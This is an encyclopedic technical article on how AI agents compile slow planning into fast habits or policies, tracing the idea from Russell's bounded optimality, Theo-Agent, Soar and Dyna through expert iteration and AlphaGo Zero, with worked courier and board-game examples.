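# Agents that turn planning into habit: how fast policies are trained on slow deliberation, and how they can drift from its goals

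## What is an agent that turns its planning into habits?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents can choose an action either by planning or by habit. When they plan, they predict at the moment of choice what each available action would lead to, and take the one with the best expected result. When they act on habit, they use a fast rule that goes straight from the situation to an action. Some of these agents learn the habit from their own planning. They plan many times, record what the planner chose, and fit the rule to that record.

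Engineers build such agents because planning is slow, and an agent that keeps meeting similar situations would otherwise solve much the same problem thousands of times. But the rule preserves the planner's answers without the predictions that justified them, so the rule and the planner can come to choose different actions.

### The basic terms

A courier starts work in a town she does not know. Her *state* is everything relevant to her next decision, such as the junction she is at, the time of day and the parcels still in the van. Her *actions* are the turns she can take. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. When she cannot see part of the state, such as a raised bridge round the corner, the policy has to use what she remembers of earlier observations.

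*Reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step, say plus 10 for a parcel delivered and minus 1 for every minute on the road. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.9 per junction, a delivery three junctions ahead counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The utility of a whole run is then

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *value function* estimates how much of this total the courier can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. A street full of waiting customers has a high value even before she has delivered anything there. Her *world model* is the map and knowledge of traffic she uses to predict what each turn leads to. *Expected utility* is the average of U over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, opens with the principle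 that the agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

### Two ways of choosing

The planner applies that principle afresh at each decision:

a⋆(s) = argmax over a of E[ U | s, a ]

The best action in state s is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a left turn takes the courier over a lifting bridge. Four times in five the bridge is down and the trip takes 8 minutes; otherwise it takes 23. The right turn always takes 12. Ignoring the discount, the left turn takes 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 23 = 11 minutes on average, so she goes left. Longer trips require much more computation. With three turns at each of ten junctions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes to compare, and even a *tree search*, which explores the branching sequences selectively, still has many to examine.

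Some months later she turns left at that junction without working anything out. London taxi drivers offer a real parallel: Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, studied how they plan street by street. In an artificial agent the habit is a policy π(s; φ), whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers φ. Training picks those numbers in advance:

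φ⋆ = argmin over φ of the average, over states s in D, of L( a⋆(s), π(s; φ) )

Here D is a set of training states and L is a loss, a number that grows as the policy's output gets further from the planner's choice. Once training ends, the agent makes each decision by evaluating π once, without predicting or comparing anything.

*PlayPolicy* (October 2026) describes a robot system that starts with a planner, which tries out candidate action sequences in a learned world model. To turn this planning into a habit, the system runs the planner inside the world model on recorded histories and sampled goals, and stores the short sequence of actions the planner selects each time. It then trains a policy to give those actions a high probability, so that the robot can act from the policy alone. The policy receives the goal as one of its inputs but never checks a predicted outcome against that goal.

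The names *direct* and *amortised* optimisation for this contrast come from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who in 2022 carried the distinction over from Bayesian statistics to argue that the two kinds of optimiser differ in how safe they are. To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses. Millidge's model case of direct optimisation is an inference problem: given a data point x, find the settings θ of an approximate distribution q that bring it as close as possible to the true distribution of some unknown quantity z. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. One published version of the formula has an argmax, which would pick out the worst approximation available. The correct form takes the minimum:

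θ⋆(x) = argmin over θ of KL[ q(z; θ) ‖ p(z | x) ]

(Millidge writes the joint distribution of x and z in place of p(z | x), which shifts the divergence by a constant but doesn't change where its minimum is.) A direct optimiser solves this minimisation again for every x, while an amortised optimiser trains a single function to estimate θ⋆ from x.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) treats control, statistics and several other fields as cases of the same problem, and distinguishes two kinds of model for solving it. A habit is a *fully amortised* model, which maps the situation to a solution without access to the objective, the function that scores solutions. A *semi-amortised* model still uses the objective, typically to improve a first guess over several steps.

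The habits discussed here are learned from a planner's example, whereas psychologists usually trace habits to a history of reward. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) takes the psychologists' view but describes the same trade-off, in which habitual choices take less computation but are less flexible. Its experiments feature a commuter who may miss a newly opened shortcut because he has driven the old road so often. Some artificial agents also differ from those discussed here because they use a world model for training but have no planner to copy. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the Dreamer systems as training a policy with their world model and then acting without planning through it, whereas a planner checks each decision against the model before executing it. Murphy calls these two uses of a model *background*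 planning and *decision-time* planning.

### What an agent can store

An action is only one of the things that planning can leave behind.

| What the agent stores | The courier's version | Work left at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| An action | "At the church, turn left" | Recognise the junction |
| A value | "From the church, the market is 11 minutes away" | Compare the places that each turn leads to |
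| A whole plan | The full route from depot to market | Follow it, and notice if a road is shut |
| A bias for later search | "Try the riverside roads first" | Plan, from a good starting guess |

Robot controllers use most of these. *Amortising Trajectory Optimisation for Residual MPC via Implicit Contact Differentiation* (2026) groups earlier methods in a similar way. Some train a policy on optimised trajectories until it can replace the planner. Others keep the planner and use a learned policy to supply its starting point. A third group makes short plans and summarises long-range information in a value at the end of each plan. PlayPolicy stores stretches of action that are longer than a single action but shorter than a whole plan.

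A stored value can save a lot of search. If the courier looks three junctions ahead and adds a remembered value for wherever she would then be, she compares 27 routes instead of 59,049. She still predicts consequences for those three junctions. But the remembered value is a sum of rewards as they were when she learned it, so it partly reflects her goal at that time. A search bias carries less of this risk, because the planner scores whatever the bias suggests before acting on it. The bias can still do harm if the search never reaches the roads it ranks last.

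### When a habit pays for itself

Suppose planning takes 2 seconds per decision, the habit takes 0.01 seconds, and building the habit costs 220,000 seconds of computing, about two and a half days. Each habitual decision saves 1.99 seconds, so the break-even point is

N = 220,000 / (2 − 0.01) ≈ 110,600 decisions

A machine that makes a decision every ten seconds, day and night, takes about 13 days to make 110,000 decisions. One that makes 300 a day takes about a year, and a habit learned from those decisions is useful only if the machine still faces much the same kind of decision by then.

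Planning may take up most of the time spent building the habit. The 220,000 seconds could consist of 100,000 planned examples at 2 seconds each, plus 20,000 seconds to fit the policy. If the agent had to plan in those 100,000 situations anyway, the examples take no extra time, and the habit makes up for the fitting time after roughly 10,050 further decisions. Mistakes increase the number of decisions needed. If each habitual choice is worse than the planned one by an amount worth, on average, one second of computing, the saving falls to 0.99 seconds per decision. Making up for the full 220,000 seconds then takes about 222,000 decisions, twice as many as without mistakes. If the average loss is above 1.99 seconds per decision, the habit never makes up for the time spent building it.

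The speed gap can be far wider than in this example. Amos reports a case from statistics in which solving a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network matched those solutions in 0.4 milliseconds. Since the surrounding program solved such a batch at every step of its training, the network shortened that training from a month to a few hours.

### Why a limited agent should want both parts

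If planning gives the better answer, a habit might look like a regrettable economy. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a reason to see it otherwise. A *perfectly rational* agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the action takes time and the world does not wait. Their example is a chess program that would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long over it. They proposed to judge programs instead of actions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs

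l_opt = argmax over l of V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in the environments **E**. Time spent thinking counts against a program automatically, since the events that occur meanwhile are part of what V scores.

Whether the best program contains both a fast and a slow procedure depends on the kind of time pressure it faces. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the program needs only the best single procedure that finishes in time. A single procedure is also enough when each second of thought reduces the reward by a fixed amount c. For example, if the habit above has a quality of 0.8 and the planner 1.0, where quality is the expected reward of the recommended action, then the net reward is 1.0 − 2c for the planner and 0.8 − 0.01c for the habit. Planning is therefore better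 as long as c is below about 0.1.

When the deadline is uncertain, an agent does better by running the habit first and then the planner than by using either alone. Suppose the deadline falls at random between 0 and 4 seconds, and when a signal marks its arrival, the agent must act on the best recommendation it has so far. The planner alone finishes half the time and earns 0.50, while the habit alone earns about 0.80. Running both earns about 0.90, because the agent can use the habit's recommendation if the planner hasn't finished. Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, in which letters arrive at random intervals and slower neural networks read the address more accurately. At the best operating speed, six letters a minute, an optimised sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the arrival times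 became more erratic.

This argument supports having both a quick procedure and a slow one, but it does not show that the quick one should copy the slow one. No network in the simulation learned from another. The reason to copy is that a planner produces worked answers, which a fast policy needs for training. The model also gives each procedure a fixed quality across all episodes, whereas a trained policy is usually good in familiar states and unreliable *out of distribution*, in states unlike those it was trained on. This unreliability is a further reason to keep the planner. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) cites a controller that replaced planning entirely and cut computation by a factor of 100 to 130, but had nothing to fall back on when the policy failed in unfamiliar states. In 1989, Russell's *Execution Architectures and Compilation* proposed that a system might become more competent,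 efficient and flexible all at once if it could use every kind of knowledge, from explicit facts to compiled reflexes, and turn one kind into another.

### What the training measures

The loss L compares the habit's output with the planner's and does not include utility. In PlayPolicy the loss is the average of −log π(a⋆), where π(a⋆) is the probability that the policy gives to the planner's choice. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions.

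Which wrong turn a habit takes can make a large difference to the courier. Suppose the planner's turn leads to a 20-minute trip, a second turn to one of 20.5 minutes, and a third into a dead end that makes it 45. Two habits each pick the planner's turn 96% of the time, but otherwise one takes the second turn and the other drives into the dead end. Both have a loss of 0.041, but the first wastes about one second per trip on average and the other wastes a minute. A third habit, which takes the 20.5-minute road on 20% of trips, has a loss more than five times as high, 0.223, but wastes only six seconds per trip on average, far less than the habit that drives into the dead end.

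Amos makes the same point in general terms. A *regression* loss measures how far the model's answer is from the known solution, but two answers equally far from it can score very differently on the objective. An *objective-based* loss avoids this problem by scoring the model's answer directly, but training can get stuck in a local optimum and often needs the gradient of the objective. Regression is still the natural choice for distilling known solutions into a faster model, particularly when the objective takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

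Training can also combine the two kinds of information. In *Fast World Planner* (2026), the planner scores many candidate action sequences in its world model, and the method uses those scores to shift the imitation target towards the better actions before training the policy on it. The paper proves that the improved target is never worse than the planner's original proposal, and gives a condition under which the trained policy keeps some of the gain. The scores still depend on the world model and the goal as written, so a mistake in either also becomes part of the habit.

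## How did early AI systems compile plans into reflex rules?

In the late 1980s, many AI researchers built symbolic planners, which used logical rules to reason with explicit facts about the world. They used the word *compilation* for turning planning into habit, by analogy with compilers, the programs that translate readable source code into fast machine code.

### Four ways to reach a decision

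Russell's 1989 paper sorted an agent's knowledge by how directly it bears on acting successfully. The knowledge ranges from declarative facts about the current state, the results of actions and the value of outcomes to compiled rules that directly specify an action. Different selections from this range yield four *execution architectures*, or ways of producing a decision.

| Architecture | What the courier has stored | What she does at the junction |
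|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic | How likely the bridge is to be up, and how long each trip takes | Calculates the expected time for each turn |
| Goal-based | Where each turn leads, and that she wants to reach the market | Looks for a route that ends at the market |
| Action-utility | "Left averages 11 minutes, right takes 12" | Picks the better number |
| Condition-action | "At this junction, turn left" | Recognises the junction |

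Compilation turns knowledge into another kind, or into a more efficient version of the same kind. A macro-operator does the second by joining several actions into one. If the courier knows that a left turn leads to the bridge and that the bridge leads to the market, she can store the two steps as a single action that takes her to the market. Compiling knowledge into another kind moves it down the table. The trip times and the probability that the bridge is open become two averages, and the averages become the rule "turn left". An agent that keeps only this rule no longer has the numbers, so it can't recalculate if the bridge starts to open more often.

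Compilation can also be approximate. An exact rule may need many conditions, which take memory to store and time to check. Furcy (1999), summarising a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), describes a compromise in which rough rules fire quickly as defaults and more precise ones override them if there is time.

How much does a rough rule lose? Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, in *The Compilation of Decision Models* (1989), worked this out for decisions between two actions that depend on one hidden fact. The courier's choice has this form, since she can't see whether the bridge is up. Suppose she can see two clues from the junction. A tall mast is on the river 60% of the time when the bridge is up and 20% of the time when it is down. The tide is high 80% of the time when the bridge is up and 40% when it is down. If the clues are independent once the bridge's position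 is fixed, each one multiplies the odds that the bridge is up by a likelihood ratio. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so with both a mast and a high tide they become

0.25 × (0.6 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 1.5

This is a probability of 60%. Turning right is quicker whenever the probability is above 4/15, about 27%, so she should turn right. In the other three combinations of clues, the probability is 20% or less, so she should turn left. A table with one entry for each of the four combinations therefore always gives the same turn as her calculation.

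With a smaller table that uses only the mast, she goes right whenever she sees one. This is the wrong choice when there is a mast but the tide is low, which happens on 12% of trips. She then spends 12 minutes on the right-hand road, when the left would have averaged 11. The smaller table is half the size and adds an average of 0.12 minutes, or about 7 seconds, to each trip. Halving a table of four entries is hardly worth the extra time, but every further clue doubles the full table, and 20 clues need 1,048,576 entries.

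Heckerman and colleagues score each design by the value of its decisions over the system's lifetime, minus penalties for delay and memory use. Their procedure adds whichever clue raises this score most, stops when no single addition helps, and then compares the result with calculating each decision afresh. They note that this search can stop too early, because two clues may be useful together when neither is useful alone. They also consider decision trees, which check a clue only where it matters. For example, the courier could look for a mast and check the tide only if she sees one, which reduces the tree from four endings to three without making her decisions worse.

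In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures*, Ogasawara and Russell (1993) combined all four of Russell's architectures in a single agent, RALPH-MEA, and illustrated it with an autonomous underwater vehicle. Each architecture takes in the same percepts and returns an action, but they differ in speed and correctness in ways that depend on the domain. Such a vehicle might use a condition-action rule to steer away from a rock and a full calculation to choose its next survey site. RALPH-MEA always has a default plan, and it compares the utility of executing that plan now with the estimated value of planning further. Russell and Wefald had argued for such a mixture because complex domains are more regular in some places than in others. According to Furcy, they wanted all four architectures both for choosing actions and for deciding what to think about.

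### Theo-Agent, a robot that learned from single plans

A system's designer can compile plans into rules in advance, but an agent can also compile them as it runs, so that it spends effort only on situations it actually meets. Mitchell's *Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (1990) describes one such agent, Theo-Agent, which controlled a Hero 2000 mobile robot that used sonar to search a laboratory for garbage cans. Blythe and Mitchell had earlier applied Theo-Agent to a simulated thermostat and a simulated robot that stacked blocks, in *On Becoming Reactive* (1989).

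The robot runs through a loop in which it senses, decides and acts. To decide, it tries four sources in order and stops at the first one that yields an action:

1. the action it has stored from an earlier cycle, if the reasons for that action still hold;
2. a learned rule that fits the present sensor readings;
3. the opening step of a plan for its current goal, which it makes now if it has none;
4. a default action, such as waiting.

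In Mitchell's example, a robot starts with no rules. Its goal is to approach anything between 25 and 100 inches away, and its sonar detects an object at 41.5 inches. The robot has no stored action or rule to use, so it plans. The planner predicts that two forward moves of 10 inches each will reduce the distance to 21.5 inches, which satisfies the goal. Before making the first move, the robot builds a rule from this plan. On the next cycle, that rule selects the second forward move without planning.

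The robot builds the rule by *explanation-based learning*. In this method, described by Minton, Carbonell and colleagues in *Explanation-based learning* (1989), a system explains why one example is an instance of a concept, then converts the explanation into a rule for recognising other instances. Most machine learning is inductive and looks instead for what many examples have in common.

In Theo-Agent, the concept is a *justified action*. The program must prove four things to show that an action is justified: the robot is pursuing a certain goal, the plan will achieve that goal, the action is the plan's first step, and the remaining steps would fail without it. The last requirement rules out pointless actions. Without it, waiting would count as justified whenever the robot could still reach its goal afterwards.

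The program then looks for the weakest conditions under which the same proof would hold. It drops every detail of the situation that the proof did not use, and widens exact readings into ranges where the proof would still hold. The remaining conditions become the "if" part of the rule.

Mitchell's main example is a rule for an action named Face.The.Object, which turns the robot towards the nearest object. In the situation that produced the rule, the object was 22 inches away at a direction reading of 10, the battery was at 100, and the robot's goal was to find out whether the object was a garbage can. It planned to face the object and then measure it with further sonar sweeps. The resulting rule recommends Face.The.Object if all of these conditions hold:

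| Condition in the rule | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The object's identity is unknown | Otherwise the robot would have no reason to identify it |
| The forward sonar reading is not between 3 and 15 inches | At that range, backing away takes priority |
| The forward sonar reading is not between 25 and 100 inches | At that range, approaching takes priority |
| The battery is above 70 | The plan requires enough charge |
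| The object is 15 to 25 inches away | The plan works at these distances |
| The object's direction is not between −5 and 5 | If it were straight ahead, the robot could measure it without turning |

The rule no longer contains the original readings of 22, 10 and 100, so it also covers an object 18 inches away at a direction of −30, even if the robot has never met one there. It also omits the goal and the plan, which it doesn't need because its conditions on the sensor readings guarantee that the goal is active and that the plan would work.

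A policy trained to minimise a loss agrees with the planner only as closely as its training allows, and designers have to measure how closely that is. Theo-Agent instead derives its rule from a proof, which requires only one example, and the rule recommends the planner's action in exactly the situations where the planner's reasoning applies. But the proof starts from the robot's model of its actions. If the model is wrong about how far a forward move carries the robot, the rule can be wrong in every situation it covers.

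### Stored beliefs and decision times

Theo-Agent also saves time by keeping its conclusions from one cycle to the next. It stores each belief with an explanation that lists the beliefs supporting it, which in turn rest on sensor readings. The belief that the robot should approach an object, for instance, depends on the forward sonar. When a reading changes and an explanation no longer holds, the program immediately deletes the belief and any others that depend on it. It works out a new value only if one is needed later. A change in an unrelated reading leaves the belief in place, so the robot can keep the same action for many cycles without deciding again.

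To limit sensing, the program refreshes only some readings, including the forward sonar, on every cycle. It deletes the others, such as the battery level, and takes them again only when a decision depends on them.

Mitchell timed three consecutive cycles in a typical run. On the first, the robot had to build a plan from scratch and took 34.3 seconds to choose an action. On the second, it built a very similar plan in 5.5 seconds because many of its stored predictions about future states were still valid. On the third, learned rules selected the same action in 0.2 seconds. The full cycle, including sensing and starting to move, fell from 36.8 seconds to 0.9, and by then the robot spent more time sensing than deciding. Mitchell presented these figures as an existence proof for a real robot with fairly simple goals, and did not suggest that every task would speed up as much.

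Mitchell also acknowledged that the rules made the robot's decisions faster but no more correct, since a rule is only as good as the planner and the action model behind it. The robot deletes outdated beliefs when what it senses changes, but Mitchell describes no equivalent procedure for withdrawing a rule when experience shows that the action model was mistaken. His group was working separately on improving the model and had preliminary results with a robot arm.

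The robot also considered its goals explicitly only when it planned, so it considered them less often as it gathered rules and planned less. This does no harm while the goals stay the same, because each rule's conditions already imply that the right goal is active. But the connection between action and goal comes to depend on proofs the robot completed earlier.

Requiring proof that a plan will succeed can also add too many conditions to a rule. To guarantee that it can pick up a cup, a robot might have to check that nobody has glued the cup to the floor. If the planner considers that possibility, the check becomes a condition of the rule, and the robot has to repeat it before every grasp. Mitchell wanted a way for the agent to skip such tests, try a plausible plan and recover if it failed. Blythe and Mitchell had already noted that when the robot can observe only part of its world, it sometimes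 can't construct a guaranteed plan.

### Soar, and the cost of too many rules

Theo-Agent compiles the choice of an action. Soar, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented as a foundation for general intelligent behaviour, also compiles smaller pieces of reasoning. Soar applies rules, and it reaches an *impasse* when they don't determine what to do next. For example, a courier program might propose both a left and a right turn but have no rule that prefers either. Soar then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, perhaps by simulating each turn. Once it finds that left is better, it traces which facts from before the impasse contributed to that result. It then creates a new rule, called a *chunk*, with those facts as its conditions and the preference for left as its conclusion. When the same facts hold again, the chunk fires and prevents the impasse.

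Like Theo-Agent's search for weakest conditions, the tracing step drops facts that played no part in the result. But a chunk can store the answer to any subgoal, so it may answer only one small question within a longer deliberation. The courier program could learn which of two roads to prefer, for example, and still plan the rest of its route.

All these systems face the *utility problem*, which Steven Minton analysed in the late 1980s while working on a planner called PRODIGY. An agent has to test a rule before it can find out whether the rule applies, so even a correct rule can slow it down. Minton expressed the worth of a rule as

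utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of testing it

By Mitchell's timings, Theo-Agent needed about 80 + 14r milliseconds to test r rules, because it went through them in sequence. The robot usually learned between 5 and 15 rules, which took 0.15 to 0.29 seconds to test. At the same rate, testing about 2,440 rules would take as long as building the robot's 34.3-second plan. Each rule adds 14 milliseconds to every decision that reaches the rules. If a rule saves 5.5 seconds of planning when it applies, it has to apply at least once in roughly 390 of those decisions to save time overall.

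Some rules take far longer than 14 milliseconds. If a rule has three conditions and each could refer to any of 50 objects, a simple matching program may have to try 50³, or 125,000, combinations. Soar researchers found the same problem and called such rules expensive chunks.

Minton had PRODIGY estimate the utility of its rules and discard those that took more time than they saved. Minton and colleagues explain that these rules control the planner's search instead of replacing it, with the aim of reducing total search time. PRODIGY learns them from successful decisions, time-consuming failures, and cases where two goals unexpectedly interfere. Mitchell suggested indexing rules better, so that the robot would test only those relevant to its current goal, and learning a rule only when its expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

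### Starting from reflexes instead

Theo-Agent has to plan before it can learn a reflex. *On Becoming Decreasingly Reactive* (Chien, Gervasio and DeJong, 1991) reverses this order. Its agent begins with simple reaction rules and learns to plan only for the goals on which those rules fail. A 1992 follow-up, *Learning to Integrate Reactivity and Deliberation in Uncertain Planning and Scheduling Problems*, uses the example of a driver leaving work to explain why such rules can fail. A right turn out of the car park is the more direct way home, but if the driver also needs bread, a left turn past the supermarket may be better. A reaction rule based only on the way home can't detect this conflict, because it doesn't predict how its action will affect other goals.

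The method starts by assigning every goal to the reaction rules. If the attempt fails, the agent identifies the goals that were not achieved and those whose actions interfered with another goal. It moves these goals to a conventional planner and tries again, repeating the process until the plan and the remaining reactions together achieve every goal or no reactive goals are left to move. The agent then generalises the successful plan by explanation-based learning and stores it with the division of goals that made it work.

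This agent also becomes more reactive in one respect, because it compiles its plans much as Theo-Agent does. Unlike this agent, however, Theo-Agent and Soar derive all their rules from deliberate plans, according to the 1992 paper, so they treat every goal deliberately even when the rules choose the actions. An agent that leaves a goal to simple reactions can take advantage of luck. For example, a delivery truck that happens to pass one of its addresses can stop and unload even though its current plan doesn't include that stop.

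As the 1992 paper acknowledges, this approach makes sense only where failures have minor consequences, the agent can try several times, and the initial reactions already handle most goals. The paper reports a working program for a simple delivery task. It also describes a comparison with a fully deliberative planner but gives no results, so the case for starting with reflexes still rested mostly on argument.

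### Dyna and learning from imagined experience

Richard Sutton's Dyna, also published in 1990, connects planning with quick reaction in yet another way. Mitchell describes it as an inductive approach, in contrast to his own. Dyna doesn't prove that an action is justified. It keeps a stored value for each action in each state and adjusts these values after real experience. It also learns a world model from the same experience, uses the model to generate imagined steps, and adjusts the values after those as well. In the common version, Dyna-Q, the same update serves for both:

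Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose the courier passes three junctions in a row and then makes a delivery worth 10. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9, α is 1, and there is no penalty for driving time. After one real trip, only the action at the last junction has a nonzero value, 10. Without imagined experience, she would need a second trip to raise the middle junction's value to 9 and a third to raise the first junction's to 8.1. With Dyna, she can replay the earlier steps in her model before setting out again, so all three values can be right after a single delivery. Dyna usually picks the steps to replay at random, so it may replay quite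 a few before reaching the useful ones.

In Russell's terms, Dyna builds up action-utility knowledge, while Theo-Agent builds up condition-action rules. Like the Dreamer systems, Dyna does not copy a planner's choices, so its values are not a habit in the strict sense used here. Their advantage over Theo-Agent's rules is that real experience keeps correcting both the values and the model. If the bridge begins to open more often, later trips will lower the value of turning left. Errors in the model still affect the values, because Dyna also updates them using imagined steps generated by the model.

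Theo-Agent learns more from each example than Dyna does with a plain table of values. One explanation covers every situation that meets its conditions, whereas the table has no useful value for a state that Dyna has neither visited nor simulated. The table also grows with the number of states, and Theo-Agent's testing time grows with the number of rules. One of the remedies Mitchell proposed for his system was a neural network of fixed size, which would be less precise but always take the same time to respond.

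## How does a neural network learn to reproduce a planner's choices?

Theo-Agent could learn a rule from a single plan, but a neural network often needs 100,000 examples or more. Training the network therefore depends on a planner that can produce many good choices. For board games, this planner is usually a tree search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a move is by simulating many games that start with it. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applies it to the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The paper uses a 9×9 board, so the first player has 81 possible opening moves.

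The program keeps a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move a in position s, it stores n(s, a), the number of times it has tried the move, and r(s, a), the total reward from those tries. It also counts its visits to the position, n(s). Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score:

UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( log n(s) / n(s, a) )

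The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is larger for moves the program has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of this second term. Suppose that after 100 visits to a position, the program has won 36 of 60 simulated games with one move and 5 of 10 with another. With c = 1, the moves score 0.88 and 1.18, so the program simulates the second move next, even though its average is lower.

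When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and plays random moves until the game ends. It then updates the counts and rewards for every move along the path. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has visited most. The counts for the other moves are also useful, because they show which alternatives the search explored most.

### Expert iteration, line by line

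Anthony and colleagues called their training method *expert iteration*. The *expert* is a tree search and the *apprentice* is a network that learns to copy it. Their algorithm has eight lines:

1. Set up an initial apprentice, which may know nothing about the game.
2. Build an expert, which is a tree search that can consult this apprentice.
3. Begin a new round.
4. Have the latest apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from its games.
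5. Run the latest expert on each position, and store its answer alongside the position.
6. Train a new apprentice to predict these answers.
7. Build a new expert, whose search consults the new apprentice.
8. Go back to line 3, until the planned number of rounds is complete.

Line 4 uses the apprentice because it plays quickly and reaches the kinds of positions it will have to handle later, an idea from DAgger, an earlier imitation method. Line 5 takes most of the running time because the search is orders of magnitude slower than the network. Many machines can share this work, since each search runs independently and its result takes up less than a kilobyte.

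Ordinary imitation stops at line 6, so the expert stays fixed and limits what the apprentice can learn. Line 7 raises that limit in every round. How much the apprentice improves in a round depends on how much better the expert is and how much of that advantage the training transfers. For example, if the expert is 200 rating points stronger and the new apprentice picks up three quarters of that lead, the apprentice gains 150 points. An online version of the algorithm keeps the answers from all earlier rounds, so each round needs fewer new searches.

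### Copying the move or copying the visits

The expert's answer in line 5 can take two forms. One is the chosen move, a⋆. The loss is then the same as in PlayPolicy, the robot system described earlier:

L_move = −log π(a⋆ | s)

The other is the whole distribution of visits:

L_visits = −Σ over a of [ n(s, a) / n(s) ] log π(a | s)

Suppose the search divides its visits among three moves, and two networks try to predict its choice.

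| | Share of search visits | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 52% | 45% | 45% |
| Move 2 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Move 3 | 3% | 3% | 52% |
| Loss on the chosen move | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loss on the visits | | 0.81 | 2.01 |

Neither network would play the search's choice, move 1. Network A gives the highest probability to a close alternative, while network B gives it to a move that the search rarely visited. The loss on the chosen move doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, but the loss on the visits is more than twice as high for B. Training on the visits therefore recovers some of the information about how bad each mistake is, which a plain imitation loss leaves out.

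Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 Hex positions. The network trained on chosen moves failed to predict the search's move 47.0% of the time, and the one trained on visit counts 47.7%. Yet the second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Since the two networks made mistakes about equally often, the second network's mistakes were probably less serious.

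They then trained the visit network on another 300,000 positions from the apprentice's own games, and it gained 120 Elo. The final network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had copied, so the two may have been equally strong. In earlier work on Atari video games, Guo and colleagues trained a network only on the moves their search chose, and it fell well short of that search even with 800,000 examples.

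The network also made the search better. Anthony and colleagues gave each move a bonus in proportion to the network's probability for it, and the guided search won 97% of games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but this hardly mattered, because the plain search won only 56% of games when they doubled its simulations instead. Starting with no knowledge of strategy, a full run of expert iteration produced a search program that beat MoHex 1.0, then the most recent Computer Olympiad champion available to the public.

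### How AlphaGo Zero trains one network on two targets

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published the same year by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that runs a similar loop. For each position, its network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v that estimates who will win. The search favours moves with a high p and evaluates each new position with v instead of playing random moves to the end of the game.

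After each search, the program turns its visit counts N(s, a) into search probabilities:

π(a) ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most-visited move. If three moves have 1,200, 300 and 100 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first move's probability rises to about 94%. The program picks each move according to these probabilities until the game ends. It then labels every position in the game with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

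Training adjusts the network's numbers θ to reduce a single loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ over a of π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the network's value estimate towards the game's actual result, and the second moves its probabilities towards those of the search. The third discourages large numbers in the network, which reduces the risk that it memorises its examples. Only the second term trains the network to copy the planner. The network learns the value from the results of games, much as a psychologist would expect habits to form through reward.

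The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took roughly 0.4 seconds. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Two other comparisons in the same work fit the Hex result that accurate prediction is a poor guide to playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on moves by human experts. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. They also compared a combined network for moves and values with two separate networks. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it judged positions better and added about 600 Elo to the program's strength.

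### Why the search improves on the network

Copying the search is worthwhile only if the search chooses better moves than the network would alone. Silver and colleagues call the search a *policy improvement operator*, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) explains mathematically what kind of improvement the search makes.

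Let q(a) be the search's estimate of each move's value, k the number of moves and N the number of simulations. Grill and colleagues showed that the visit counts of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, approximate the solution of this problem:

ȳ = argmax over y of [ Σ y(a) q(a) − λ KL(p ‖ y) ],  where λ = c√N / (k + N)

The sum is the expected value of choosing moves with probabilities y. The KL term penalizes departures from the network's probabilities p. Its weight λ shrinks as simulations accumulate, so the search relies on the network at first and then increasingly on its own results.

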